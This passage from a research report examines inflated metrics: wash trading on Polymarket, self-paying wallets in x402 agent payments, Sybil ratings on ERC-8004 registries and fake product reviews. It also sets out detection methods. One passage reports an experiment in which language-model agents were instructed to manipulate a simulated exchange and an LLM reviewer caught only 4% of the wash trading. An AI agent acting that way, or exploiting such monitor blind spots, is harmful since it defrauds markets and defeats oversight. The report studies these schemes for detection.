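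Direct payments between wallets, which the blockchain also records, provide some independent support for the network score. Sirolly and colleagues traced the money behind the 1,028-wallet network to a wallet called "fengchu", which sent about $5,000 to each of six others in October 2024. If that $30,000 was all the network had, it turned its money over more than 13,000 times. In the week of 28 October, the network accounted for 70% of the dollar volume in Polymarket's sports markets. The network score, which does not use payments, flagged 99.9% of the trading inside the network.

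Data on speed and price, which the formula does not use, also support the findings. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44% of high-scoring wallets typically did so in under a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones. The price typically moved by less than a cent for 96% of the high-scoring wallets and 35% of the low-scoring ones.

The score found no wash trading in the three largest markets, including the two on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win the 2024 presidential election, which conflicts with earlier research. Schwartz (2024), in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*, reported that researchers had found the site full of wash trading. One of the firms involved, Chaos Labs, put it at about a third of the volume in the presidential market. Chaos Labs did not publish that report, so outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate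 is closer. The Columbia result of zero means that no threshold separated suspicious wallets from the rest well enough. This could easily happen in a huge market where wash traders keep trading with genuine customers, so the result is not evidence that the market was free of wash trading.

### Why other estimates are lower

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets over 28 days in February and March 2026. In the median market, 0.97% of trading looked like wash trading, and the highest figure was 22.2%. Dubach counted a trade only if the same wallet was on both sides, or if two wallets swapped the roles of buyer and seller within 128 blocks, a little over four minutes. This method misses long chains, triangles and large clusters of wallets, so Dubach describes the figure as a lower bound. However, it could also count honest trades, because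 two market-making programs could trade in both directions within four minutes.

Catching fewer patterns explains only part of the gap. Dubach reports a median across markets, while the Columbia team's main figure covers all volume. The Columbia method found no wash trading in more than 90% of markets, so its median is zero. The two studies also cover different periods, and 58% of Dubach's markets concern cryptocurrencies, where the Columbia team found the least wash trading.

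*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) provides the other recent figure. It studied whether Polymarket prices give early warning of wars and other events, and it removed wash trades first because they can move prices without carrying information. Using the Columbia method with the same settings, it flagged 13.8% of the shares. This figure covers only the markets in the study, which are mostly about geopolitical conflicts. It is close to the Columbia team's 12% for politics, so the two results do not conflict much.

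Fan and colleagues also calculated the scores from those markets alone. A wallet that wash trades in sports may therefore look innocent in a market about Iran, and two strangers who happen to open and close positions against each other in a thin market may look like wash traders. The Columbia team used each wallet's trading across the whole site partly to avoid accusing such strangers.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses a much simpler test to exclude purchases by wallets that traded with very few others. It squares each counterparty's share of a wallet's trading, adds up the squares, and flags any wallet with a total of 0.5 or more. This flagged 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the dollars that buyers spent. The test probably flags too many wallets and too little volume, because it excludes a newcomer who has made one trade with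 one counterparty (a score of 1) but keeps a wash trader who spreads trades evenly over 200 wallets (a score of 0.005).

| Work | Trades covered | What it flags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | Whole site, Nov 2022 to Oct 2025 | Clusters of wallets that close positions | 24.2% of shares |
| Fan and colleagues | Mostly geopolitical markets, to Sept 2026 | The same | 13.8% of shares |
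| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Two-outcome markets, Nov 2022 to Mar 2026 | Buyers with few counterparties | 3.9% of dollars |
| Dubach | 600 markets, Feb to Mar 2026 | Quick reversals between two wallets | 0.97% in the median market |

### The missing ground truth

None of these percentages has a known error rate, because nobody outside the schemes knows which trades were fake. Without identity checks, even the exchange may not know who owns a wallet.

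The Columbia team tried to fill the gap by assembling 18 clusters of wallets that almost certainly belonged together, based on payments, similar names and trading records, and frequent trades with one another. The table shows how much of the trading inside six of these clusters was flagged by the network score and by Victor and Weintraud's cycle matching.

| Cluster | Wallets | Cycle matching | Network score |
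|---|---|---|---|
| zhongxin | 492 | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 0.0% | 93.3% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | 0.1% | 90.9% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 5.7% | 94.4% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 72.2% | 8.7% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 30.0% | 0.0% |

The network score does far better overall. Across the whole site, it flagged 80.5% of the volume that cycle matching found, while cycle matching flagged only 26.5% of the volume that the network score found. But the comparison favors the network score, because the team found some of the clusters by looking for wallets that traded almost exclusively with one another, the same pattern the score detects. Wash traders who also trade freely with the public would be missing from both the clusters and the volume the score flags.

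False positives are even harder to measure. The best evidence that they are rare is that a fixed threshold of 0.8 flags almost nothing before June 2024, although people had been trading on the site for a year and a half by then. A method that mistook ordinary trading for wash trading should have flagged a good deal of it in that time. This suggests that the method rarely flags ordinary customers by mistake, but it is weaker evidence about trading programs, which may have become more common since.

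The monasa cluster shows how wash traders can keep their scores low. Its central wallet sold 12,000 shares to three partners, bought them back and repeated this 280 times in a few hours with new partners, but always kept at least 3,000 shares. If such a wallet holds its remaining shares until the market settles, it never closes its position, so its x0 is 0 while its partners' is 1. The equations are then the same as for the market maker and its customers, and the central wallet scores 1/3 and its partners 2/3, well below the lowest threshold. The Fantasy wallets also left a few shares unsold and mixed in genuine bets, but not enough to avoid detection.

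For the same reason, nobody can be sure why detected wash trading fell below 5% in the summer of 2025. Polymarket may have cracked down, or wash traders may have stopped closing their positions. The Columbia team suggests relying more on *open interest*, the total value of the shares still outstanding. The wallets in Pennsylvania could trade the same 7,291 shares 90 times, but only the first purchase could add to open interest. To raise it further, they would have had to tie up more money.

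### Fees, the token and the platforms' responses

When the Columbia study appeared, a Polymarket spokesperson told Beyoud that the company was reviewing it and had no immediate comment. According to Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026), WIRED reported in October 2026 that researchers had found $284 million in questionable trades on Ethiopia's election. As in the Romanian market, much of the volume was in shares of candidates with little chance of winning. Polymarket told WIRED that it had "immediately flagged this activity, investigated, and blocked the accounts from trading", but did not explain why the trades had gone on for months.

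Fees should deter wash trading more than blocking wallets does, because a wash trader pays them on every trade. A 0.1% fee would have cost the 1,028-wallet network about $407,000, roughly 800 times what it actually lost. Some Polymarket markets had fees by March 2026, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compare markets with and without them, but they study betting returns, not wash trading. The token's effect is also unclear. Slashdot still described token rewards as "potential" in October 2026, a year after Polymarket confirmed its plans, so traders probably still had an incentive to build up a record of activity.

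Polymarket's main rival, Kalshi, checks its customers' identities, but it has also paid them to trade. A volume incentive it launched in September 2025 covered only trades priced between 3 and 97 cents, which rules out the penny-share trick. In September 2026, Kalshi denied rumours of wash trading in its perpetuals (contracts with no expiry date) and explained how its trader incentives work (Kalshi, 2026). Kalshi does not run on a blockchain, so outsiders cannot use the network score to test the rumours.

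## Payments between software agents

Unlike wash traders, programs that pay one another for services can inflate a count without a market where something is bought and sold, because a payment requires only a payer and a payee. The most widely quoted count comes from x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025 so that programs could pay for web services automatically. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on a single blockchain by the third quarter of 2026.

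### How an x402 payment works

A web server that cannot supply a page returns a numbered code, such as 404 for "Not Found". Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* recounts that engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997, but fixed card fees made payments of a few cents uneconomic. The code went unused until x402 adopted it.

Suppose a farm's purchasing agent wants a frost forecast that costs one cent.

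1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address of a wallet to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for the payment, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A company called a *facilitator* checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network's transaction fee.
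5. The server sends the forecast.

The blockchain transfer is the *settlement*. It records the amount and the two wallets, but not the request in step 1 or the forecast in step 5, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the seller delivered anything.

An outsider cannot be sure that a transfer belongs to x402, because on the blockchain it looks like any other authorised transfer of USDC (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only authorised transfers that a known x402 facilitator had submitted. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, they found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. Looser rules give much larger totals. All authorised USDC transfers on Base in that period came to $772 million, and all USDC transfers sent by the addresses that had ever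 submitted an authorised one came to $42.3 billion.

### Why people read the count as demand

Chainalysis presented its total as a sign that developers increasingly give their agents their own budgets. It also found that the median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and that the share of active wallets that received another deposit within 30 days rose from about 71% to about 90%. Visa described 109.6 million payments, a total that excluded suspected wash trades, as "sustained machine-native demand at scale".

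However, a running total cannot fall, and the activity behind this one had collapsed. Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reported in September that x402 volume had dropped 93% since the start of the year. In Ling and colleagues' data, November and December 2025 account for 78% of all settlements. Paying wallets were already declining in those months, from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December, while average payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920, which is the opposite of what a market gaining customers would normally show.

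Chainalysis's deposit figures are ambiguous too, because an operator that sets up wallets to pay itself will also fund them, start them at once and refill them when they run low. In one group of wallets on Base, the receiving wallet got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

Some rewards depend directly on the payment count. The website x402scan ranks services by completed payments, and promoters of several crypto tokens cite payment numbers as a reason to buy them.

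### What a fake payment costs

An operator that pays itself keeps the money, and the facilitator covers the network fee, so generating these payments costs the operator almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimated that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million settlements for about $355,583 in network fees, roughly a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay.

That estimate is based on 39 transaction receipts from one day in June, and its plausible range is $96,000 to $554,000. A larger sample of 612 receipts, spread across facilitators and months, gave an estimate of $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent per settlement. This lower figure is probably more accurate, because fees were lower in the busy months of November and December.

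Operators also need money to circulate, but they get nearly all of it back. The largest recipient on Base, a service called lnpay, took in $415,765 through 31.6 million settlements and returned 98.34% of it to the wallet that funded the payers. The remaining $6,917 comes to about 0.02 cents per settlement.

On 1 January 2026 Coinbase, which handled 64% of the settlements in the study, began charging a fee for each one. The daily count dropped by about 684,000, the start of the largest lasting fall in the study period. The drop is consistent with much of the activity being worth doing only while it was free, but several large groups of wallets also wound down within days of the change, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

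### Why older wash-trading tests fail

Tests for fake trades on crypto exchanges often flag customers who do not behave like people. On x402, honest customers are also programs. Tests based on timing, round numbers or Benford's law would therefore flag an honest agent that buys a one-cent forecast every ten minutes, day and night. Tests that use prices or order books cannot be applied, because a plain payment has neither.

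Shared funding is also much weaker evidence of Sybil identities in agent payments than in other settings, where it is one of the best clues. Companies that provide wallets for other people's agents commonly fund all the wallets from one treasury. On a blockchain, this looks just like one operator funding many fake customers.

Inspecting payments one by one does not help much either. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, ran a simulated exchange with ten language-model agents, some of them instructed to manipulate it. Another language model reviewed each financial request and blocked 46% of those it labelled as attempts to hype a token and then sell it, but only 4% of those it labelled as wash trading. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the reviewer's narrow view, since it could see a suspicious sale in a single request but not a pattern spread over several agents.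 The experiment does not show how common such schemes are, because the manipulative agents were following instructions.

### The value-closure test

Ling and colleagues ask where the money ends up. Suppose an operator gives 100 wallets $1 each, and every wallet makes 100 one-cent payments to a central wallet, or *hub*. The blockchain then records 10,000 payments totaling $100. If the hub returns the $100 to the operator, who hands it out again, ten rounds will produce 100,000 payments totaling $1,000 from the same $100, without any money reaching an outsider.

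An honest data company with 100 customers could produce the same 10,000 payments in the first round, but an independent seller then keeps the money or spends it elsewhere. x402 does not require a seller to return it to whoever funded its customers. The *value-closure test* checks whether money leaves the group of wallets that sent it or circulates within the group. It works the same way whether the payers are people, scripts or language models.

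To apply the test, researchers need to know which wallets belong together. Ling and colleagues linked wallets into a cluster if they shared a funder and almost all of that funder's money went to one hub and the wallets paying it. A shared funder alone is not enough, because an exchange such as Binance funds the wallets of unrelated customers all over the blockchain. They also linked batches of wallets whose addresses shared an ending too unusual to be a coincidence. Ling and colleagues then sorted the settlements into three classes.

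- *Fictitious*: the payer and the payee are the same wallet, or both belong to a cluster from which no money at all escapes.
- *Internal*: the payer and the payee belong to the same cluster, but some money does leave it.
- *Unattributed*: the payee is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer does not belong to any known cluster.

The rule for classifying payments as fictitious is so strict that all payments from lnpay's cluster to its hub count as internal instead, because the hub did not return 1.66% of its receipts. Unattributed payments may be genuine, or they may come from an operator whose wallets the method failed to link.

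### What the test found on Base

| Class | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Nearly all of the fictitious settlements came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three wallets stopped within two seconds of each other on the 28th. Another four clusters sent $779,489 to their hubs, and all of that money stayed within the clusters.

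The internal settlements are also concentrated, with three clusters making 80% of them. One of the three, lnpay's, had 337 paying wallets. In another, four wallets made 8.9 million payments to the hub of a service called ainalyst, while only 1,139 payments from the cluster went to anyone else. Counting wallets understates this concentration, because three operators account for more than half of all settlements, but it takes the 112 busiest paying wallets to pass the same mark.

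The internal class depends on how well the clustering works. At least two kinds of evidence support most of it, such as a common funder and money returning to that funder. If every cluster with only one kind of evidence were really a set of independent customers, the fictitious and internal classes would still make up 72% of settlements, compared with 85% in the main result.

Time of day provides a partial check on the classification, which does not use it. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, on a scale where 0 means a constant rate. The median was 0.08 for payers in the fictitious class and 0.12 for those in operators' clusters. For payers of publicly listed services that belonged to no known operator, it was 0.79, which suggests that their activity followed people's working days. But an agent making genuine payments around the clock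 would also score near 0.

### How much was genuine

Ling and colleagues set an upper limit of $20.3 million by counting everything they could not prove fictitious. This is generous because it includes internal payments in which the same dollars circulated repeatedly. Excluding those payments lowers the limit to $12.8 million.

The low end of Ling and colleagues' range is $187,861, the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Genuine spending could be much higher, because the catalogue leaves out private services. The $187,861 is the best positive evidence of real sales, but it is not a guaranteed minimum. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between a payer and a listed service does not prove that they have different owners.

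x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) links about $32,900 of payments on Base to catalogued sellers over 30 days, as of 12 October. This is similar in size to the lower figure from the earlier Base study, which works out at about $20,000 per 30 days. x402intel is a small data vendor, and its total may include sellers that paid themselves.

The number of services listed is also inflated. In June 2026 the catalogue listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base, but these listings pointed to only 811 different recipients. Two of the recipients had posted 77% of the listings and earned a combined total of about $2,234. Only 249 of the 811 had ever earned $10 or more.

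Ling and colleagues also tried to judge the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers, and statistical models trained on those labels classed 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This result adds little because the labellers saw only summaries of behaviour, and honest agents share many of the habits that look suspicious.

### Could the internal payments be a company's own ledger?

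An innocent arrangement could explain many internal settlements. A company might hold its customers' money, give each customer's agent a wallet, and use x402 to record what the agents consume. The customers would pay the company by card or bank transfer, and the company would move the money in its hub back to the treasury to use again. The blockchain would show a nearly closed loop, although real customers had bought real services.

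The company behind lnpay might work this way. Its payment page carries the name AIsa. The research firm Four Pillars examined a burst of payments on the Polygon blockchain to a platform with the same name, which sells agents data from X and similar sites. Between 18 and 31 January 2026, 30 new wallets made about 1.93 million of the 2.10 million x402 payments on Polygon. Almost all the payments were for exactly one cent and went to the same address. Each wallet made between 3,771 and 3,860 payments a day, and all 30 wallets nearly stopped paying on 1 February.

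Thirty independent customers were unlikely to buy such similar amounts, so one party probably controlled the wallets. That party could still have been spreading real customers' requests evenly across them. Four Pillars considered two explanations, a large test of a working service and an attempt to inflate the numbers, and concluded that blockchain data alone was not enough to tell which was correct. Records of delivered data, or of customers' payments to AIsa, could provide the missing evidence.

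Even if the activity is innocent, the 31.6 million settlements do not represent that many purchases from independent sellers. Ling and colleagues compare them to entries in the internal books of a payment processor such as Stripe, which are not counted as sales by new merchants. The settlements may reflect real demand, but an outsider cannot tell how much.

### The estimates from TRM Labs and Artemis

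TRM Labs, a company that traces blockchain payments, published its own estimate in September 2026 in *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026). Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half of the original value.

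This is close to the 46% of value that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious, but the two results are not independent because both methods remove self-payments, which make up most of the fictitious value on Base. The other screens are easy to pass. A hub with 337 paying wallets, like lnpay's, has far more than ten buyers even if one operator controls every wallet.

Hodge then used two tests to estimate how much of the remaining money came from AI agents. The looser test required payments that averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required a wallet to make such payments for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to pay more than one seller. The looser test classed 7.5% of the money, about $1.9 million, as apparently agentic, and the stricter test classed 0.6%, about $154,000.

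These percentages measure something narrower than the Base study does. A weather script that buys a forecast every hour for a real farm counts as genuine demand in the Base study, but TRM's tests reject it because it always pays the same price. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would also reject a language-model agent that kept buying one service at a fixed price, so the true share of agents could be higher.

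The data company Artemis uses a filter that flags wallets for paying themselves or passing money in circles. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* reports that, for the same 30 days, x402's website showed $24 million in payments, blockchain data showed about $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after Artemis's filter. From x402's launch to 21 April 2026, the filtered total was $15.0 million. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that a further analysis by Visa and Artemis put the total at $19 million and found that about 4,000 wallets did 90% of the spending.

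Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret to make it harder to evade, so outsiders cannot check it. The filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and early February 2026, but it did not flag the 30 wallets on Polygon. Those wallets probably made more than half of the 3.6 million payments that Artemis classed as real in the second half of January.

The overall numbers also suggest that the filter is lenient. Ling and colleagues found 20.5 million unattributed settlements on Base and 49.5 million settlements of all kinds on Solana. Even if all 70 million were genuine, adding the roughly 13 million that TRM's total allows for Polygon gives only about 83 million. Artemis's 109.6 million must therefore include many payments that the value-closure test would classify as internal or fictitious, unless the two teams count settlements very differently.

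| Estimate | Before filtering | After filtering | Narrowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base, Sept 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million | $187,861 to listed services |
| Hodge, three blockchains, May 2025 to Sept 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million | $154,000 to $1.9 million from apparent agents |
| Artemis, as given by Visa, May 2025 to April 2026 | Higher, not comparable | $15.0 million | None |

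TRM and Artemis both have a stake in the subject. TRM sells monitoring to firms that must comply with financial rules, and Hodge ends by calling for "agentic compliance". Artemis sells data, and Sacra's *Artemis shifting to enterprise data contracts* identifies product and strategy teams at payment companies as Artemis's chance to grow. Visa paid for the research with Artemis, is building payment services for agents, and belongs to the foundation that runs x402. All three would benefit from a large market. TRM's low estimate of agent spending is therefore somewhat more credible, because it runs against TRM's interest, while the choice to call Artemis's filtered total "demand" deserves more caution.

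## Ratings, reviews and popularity counts

A purchasing agent that cannot tell a seller's real customers from the seller's own wallets may look at ratings instead. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed a public rating system for agents in *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. The system went live there on 29 January 2026 and reached two other blockchains, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), a few days later.

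### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 consists of three public lists. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that nobody had deployed it on any of the three blockchains by 13 May 2026.

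A rating is a number with up to two free-text labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file with more detail. A program looking up an agent picks a set of reviewers and gets back the average of their ratings. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner or operator, but accepts them from any other wallet.

Early drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise a customer before that customer could rate it. This stopped strangers from posting bad ratings, but an owner could still authorise a thousand of their own wallets, and a later draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks remained possible. The deployed version dropped the requirement, so a competitor can now lower an agent's score as easily as its owner can raise it.

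The number of registered agents is also a poor guide to how many exist. Registrations had reached 173,473 by 13 May, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of the agents on Ethereum had received no ratings by 9 June.

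### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* sets out four conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on an average rating, and finds that the registry meets none of them.

**Commensurability** means that all the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. On Base, the 732 ratings labelled "revenues" average about 1,640, while the 2,946 labelled "trade" are all zero. Sorting by label does not solve the problem. Ethereum has 19 ratings labelled "review", some apparently out of 5 and others out of 100, with a median of 4 and a mean of 36.5. QuickNode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry, calculates its scores only from ratings between 0 and 100 whose labels suggest a quality score. This excludes the revenue figures but cannot distinguish a 4 out of 5 from a 4 out of 100.

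**Robustness** means that a few hostile ratings cannot move the average very far. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating can move the average to any target t if its value is

(n + 1)t − nm

The registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, so in practice a single rating can always bring an agent's average down to zero. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would be enough.

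Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would block that trick, but not a slower one. Raising the average from m to t would then take

n(t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median one needs only a single rating of 100 to get there.

**Groundedness** means that each rating comes from a real transaction. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the type x402 uses. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, so a missing payment does not prove that a rating is fake.

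A declared proof of payment is not much better, because the registry does not check it. Checking would help only a little, because the x402 data showed that an operator can pay itself for a fraction of a cent and get nearly all of the money back.

Individual ratings suggest that some reviewers never used the service. QuickNode lists a rating from 10 June in which a wallet gave 81 for "accuracy" to an agent that claims to detect Sybil identities, and one from eight days earlier in which a different wallet gave another Sybil detector 95 for "successRate". Both reviewers said, in identical words, that they had looked at the agent's registration and confirmed that it responded. Neither mentioned testing whether it could detect anything.

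**Economic soundness** means that changing a score costs more than the change is worth. A rating costs only the network fee, with a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. On Base, the median agent with traceable x402 income had earned $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. That ratio overstates the profit, since $0.70 is an agent's whole income and nobody has measured how much of it depends on ratings. But at the median fee on Base, a false rating only has to bring in more than $0.0027 to be profitable.

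### How many of the reviewers are Sybil identities

The same study estimated how many reviewers were Sybil identities by tracing which wallet had first sent money to each one. It flagged reviewers as coordinated if their funding led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
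| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Replacing the average with a median, as the study recommends, would stop a single extreme rating from distorting the score. It would not help much on BSC and Base, where flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ratings.

The flag is weak evidence because, as in agent payments, unrelated customers of one exchange can share a funder. The study ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but this usually doesn't filter out exchanges, which tend to pay out from ordinary wallets. The evidence is weakest on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote only about three ratings each.

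The evidence from BSC is much stronger. Twenty wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and rated only 312 agents. They posted 6,295 of these ratings in a single day, and 73% of all their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten ratings of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Their operator had funded them through a smart contract, so the shared-funder rule would have missed them. The percentages in the table could therefore be too low as well as too high.

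The operators' motives are less clear. On Ethereum, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 11 points among agents that had other ratings left, as one would expect if sellers were promoting themselves. On BSC, removing them raised the median score by 9.1 points. An owner is unlikely to pay for a long run of 70s, so the BSC ratings may come from a script that gives many agents some history or from an automated testing service, neither of which would provide twenty independent opinions.

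Comparing ratings across blockchains avoids the funding question. If the ratings measured quality, an agent with a good score on one blockchain should tend to have a good score on another. For 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC. Such a narrow range would weaken any correlation, and it also makes the BSC score nearly useless for choosing between them.

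OB-David found that registered agents seldom rate one another on Ethereum and that most ratings come from ordinary accounts, which could be operated by either people or programs. One reader replied to OB-David's post that agents may also evaluate each other privately, off the blockchain.

### Why copying defeats any symmetric score

Better averages and filters would fix some of these faults, but a whole class of scores shares one weakness. A *reputation function* takes a record of who rated or trusted whom and gives each participant a score. It is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping participants' names only swaps their scores. An average of everyone's ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by the links between them.

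Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function can resist Sybil identities. The proof works by copying the entire network. Suppose 50 weather services rate one another, and Brolly, the invented service from the start of this report, ranks 30th.

1. Brolly's owner creates 50 new accounts, one to imitate each service, including Brolly.
2. Wherever one real service has rated another, the owner makes the corresponding copies post the same rating.
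3. The record now has two identical halves. Swapping every service with its copy leaves the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric function has to give each copy the same score as its original.
4. The copy of the top-ranked service ties for first place, and it belongs to Brolly's owner.

The only symmetric scoring functions that an attacker can't manipulate by adding extra identities are ones that give everybody the same score, which are useless. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of this theorem, which holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

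Copying a network on ERC-8004 is cheap because fees are low. At the median fee on each blockchain, reproducing all 155,300 ratings from the study would cost about $620, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

The theorem assumes a fixed record without dates. A function that gives more weight to older ratings could distinguish the copies from the originals, since the copies are newer. But it would also disadvantage honest newcomers, and a patient attacker can create accounts long before using them.

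### Scores that start from the reader

The theorem does not rule out functions that treat some participants differently from others. These functions usually calculate scores from the position of a particular reader, who at least knows that their own account is real. Each statement of trust works like a pipe with a limited capacity, and a service's score is the *maximum flow*, the most that could run from the reader to the service through all the pipes at once.

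Suppose a farm's agent trusts a cooperative at 10 and a neighbour at 4. The cooperative trusts Brolly at 3, and the neighbour trusts Brolly at 2, so Brolly's score is 3 + 2 = 5. Brolly's owner can add a thousand accounts that trust one another at a million, but none of them can score more than 5, because any trust that reaches them must first pass through the two links into Brolly.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, state that maximum flow also protects the ranking, but Loiseau states that it does not. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the farm's agent trusts Brolly at 4 and a rival at 2, and Brolly trusts the rival at 3. The rival scores 5 and Brolly scores 4. If Brolly's owner opens a new account that nobody trusts, and that account trusts the rival in Brolly's place, the rival drops to 2 and Brolly overtakes it with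 its score still at 4.

PathRank does not have this problem because it ranks participants by the length of the shortest path from the reader. Brolly cannot be on the shortest path to a service that is closer to the reader than Brolly is, so it cannot push that service down. Loiseau lists PathRank as resistant to Sybil identities in both score and rank.

Stannat and colleagues point out that capping each identity's score doesn't cap the total. If each of Brolly's thousand accounts scores 5 and the directory adds up recommendations weighted by score, the owner gets 5,000. The remedy is to calculate the flow to all of the recommending accounts together, so that the two pipes into Brolly limit the whole group to 5.

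*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to agents' payments. An ERC-8004 score does not imply a spending limit, so a buyer that trusts a highly rated seller may risk any amount of money. In *AgentValve*, honest agents set capacities for the trust they extend, and a malicious agent cannot increase those capacities by creating more identities or inflating the capacities between its own accounts.

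Under these methods, an honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet scores zero. Each reader also sees a different score, so a shop cannot show everybody the same star rating. The limits also depend on honest participants choosing carefully whom to trust. If four hundred honest agents all trust Brolly because of the same blogger's note, their trust is genuine and Brolly scores high, but the score still rests on one week of testing.

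### Fake product reviews

Most online shops show every customer the same average star rating, which is a symmetric score. Amazon and other large shops try to link reviews to purchases or make accounts harder to create, and sellers have responded by recruiting real customers. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for people to write fake reviews. Products whose sellers bought reviews got higher ratings for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that fake reviews mostly promoted poor products, and that genuine customers eventually corrected the ratings.

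A seller can generate a review with a language model for almost nothing, but posting it still requires an account and often a purchase. The Transparency Company, a firm that investigates fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged nearly 14% likely to be fake and 2.3 million, or about 3%, to be partly or entirely machine-written. The two groups can differ, because a satisfied customer may use a chatbot to tidy up a real review and a paid reviewer may write a false one by hand.

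Programs increasingly read the reviews too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' prices, positions, ratings and review counts. Better ratings and more reviews made shopping agents more likely to choose a product, but the size of the effect differed greatly between models. A seller who buys reviews can therefore influence these agents as well as people. Automatic review summaries may add to the problem, because they can present a phrase that one seller paid forty people to write as something "many customers" mention.

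### How dense-block detection works

Fake reviewers can easily change their wording, but hiding which products they review is harder. Sellers hire from the same pools of people, so their products end up with many reviewers in common, which is rare for ordinary products in a shop with millions of customers. In a second study, published in 2022, He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and two colleagues used the fake-review purchases they had seen on Facebook as ground truth. They found that products with fake reviews were tightly clustered in the network of shared reviewers, and that clustering methods could identify them without training on known examples.

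FRAUDAR, which Hooi and colleagues introduced in 2016, searches such a network for its densest part. In its simplest form, the density of a group of reviewers and products is

number of reviews within the group / (number of reviewers + number of products)

Suppose ten paid reviewers each review the same five products, and 100 ordinary customers each review two of 40 other products.

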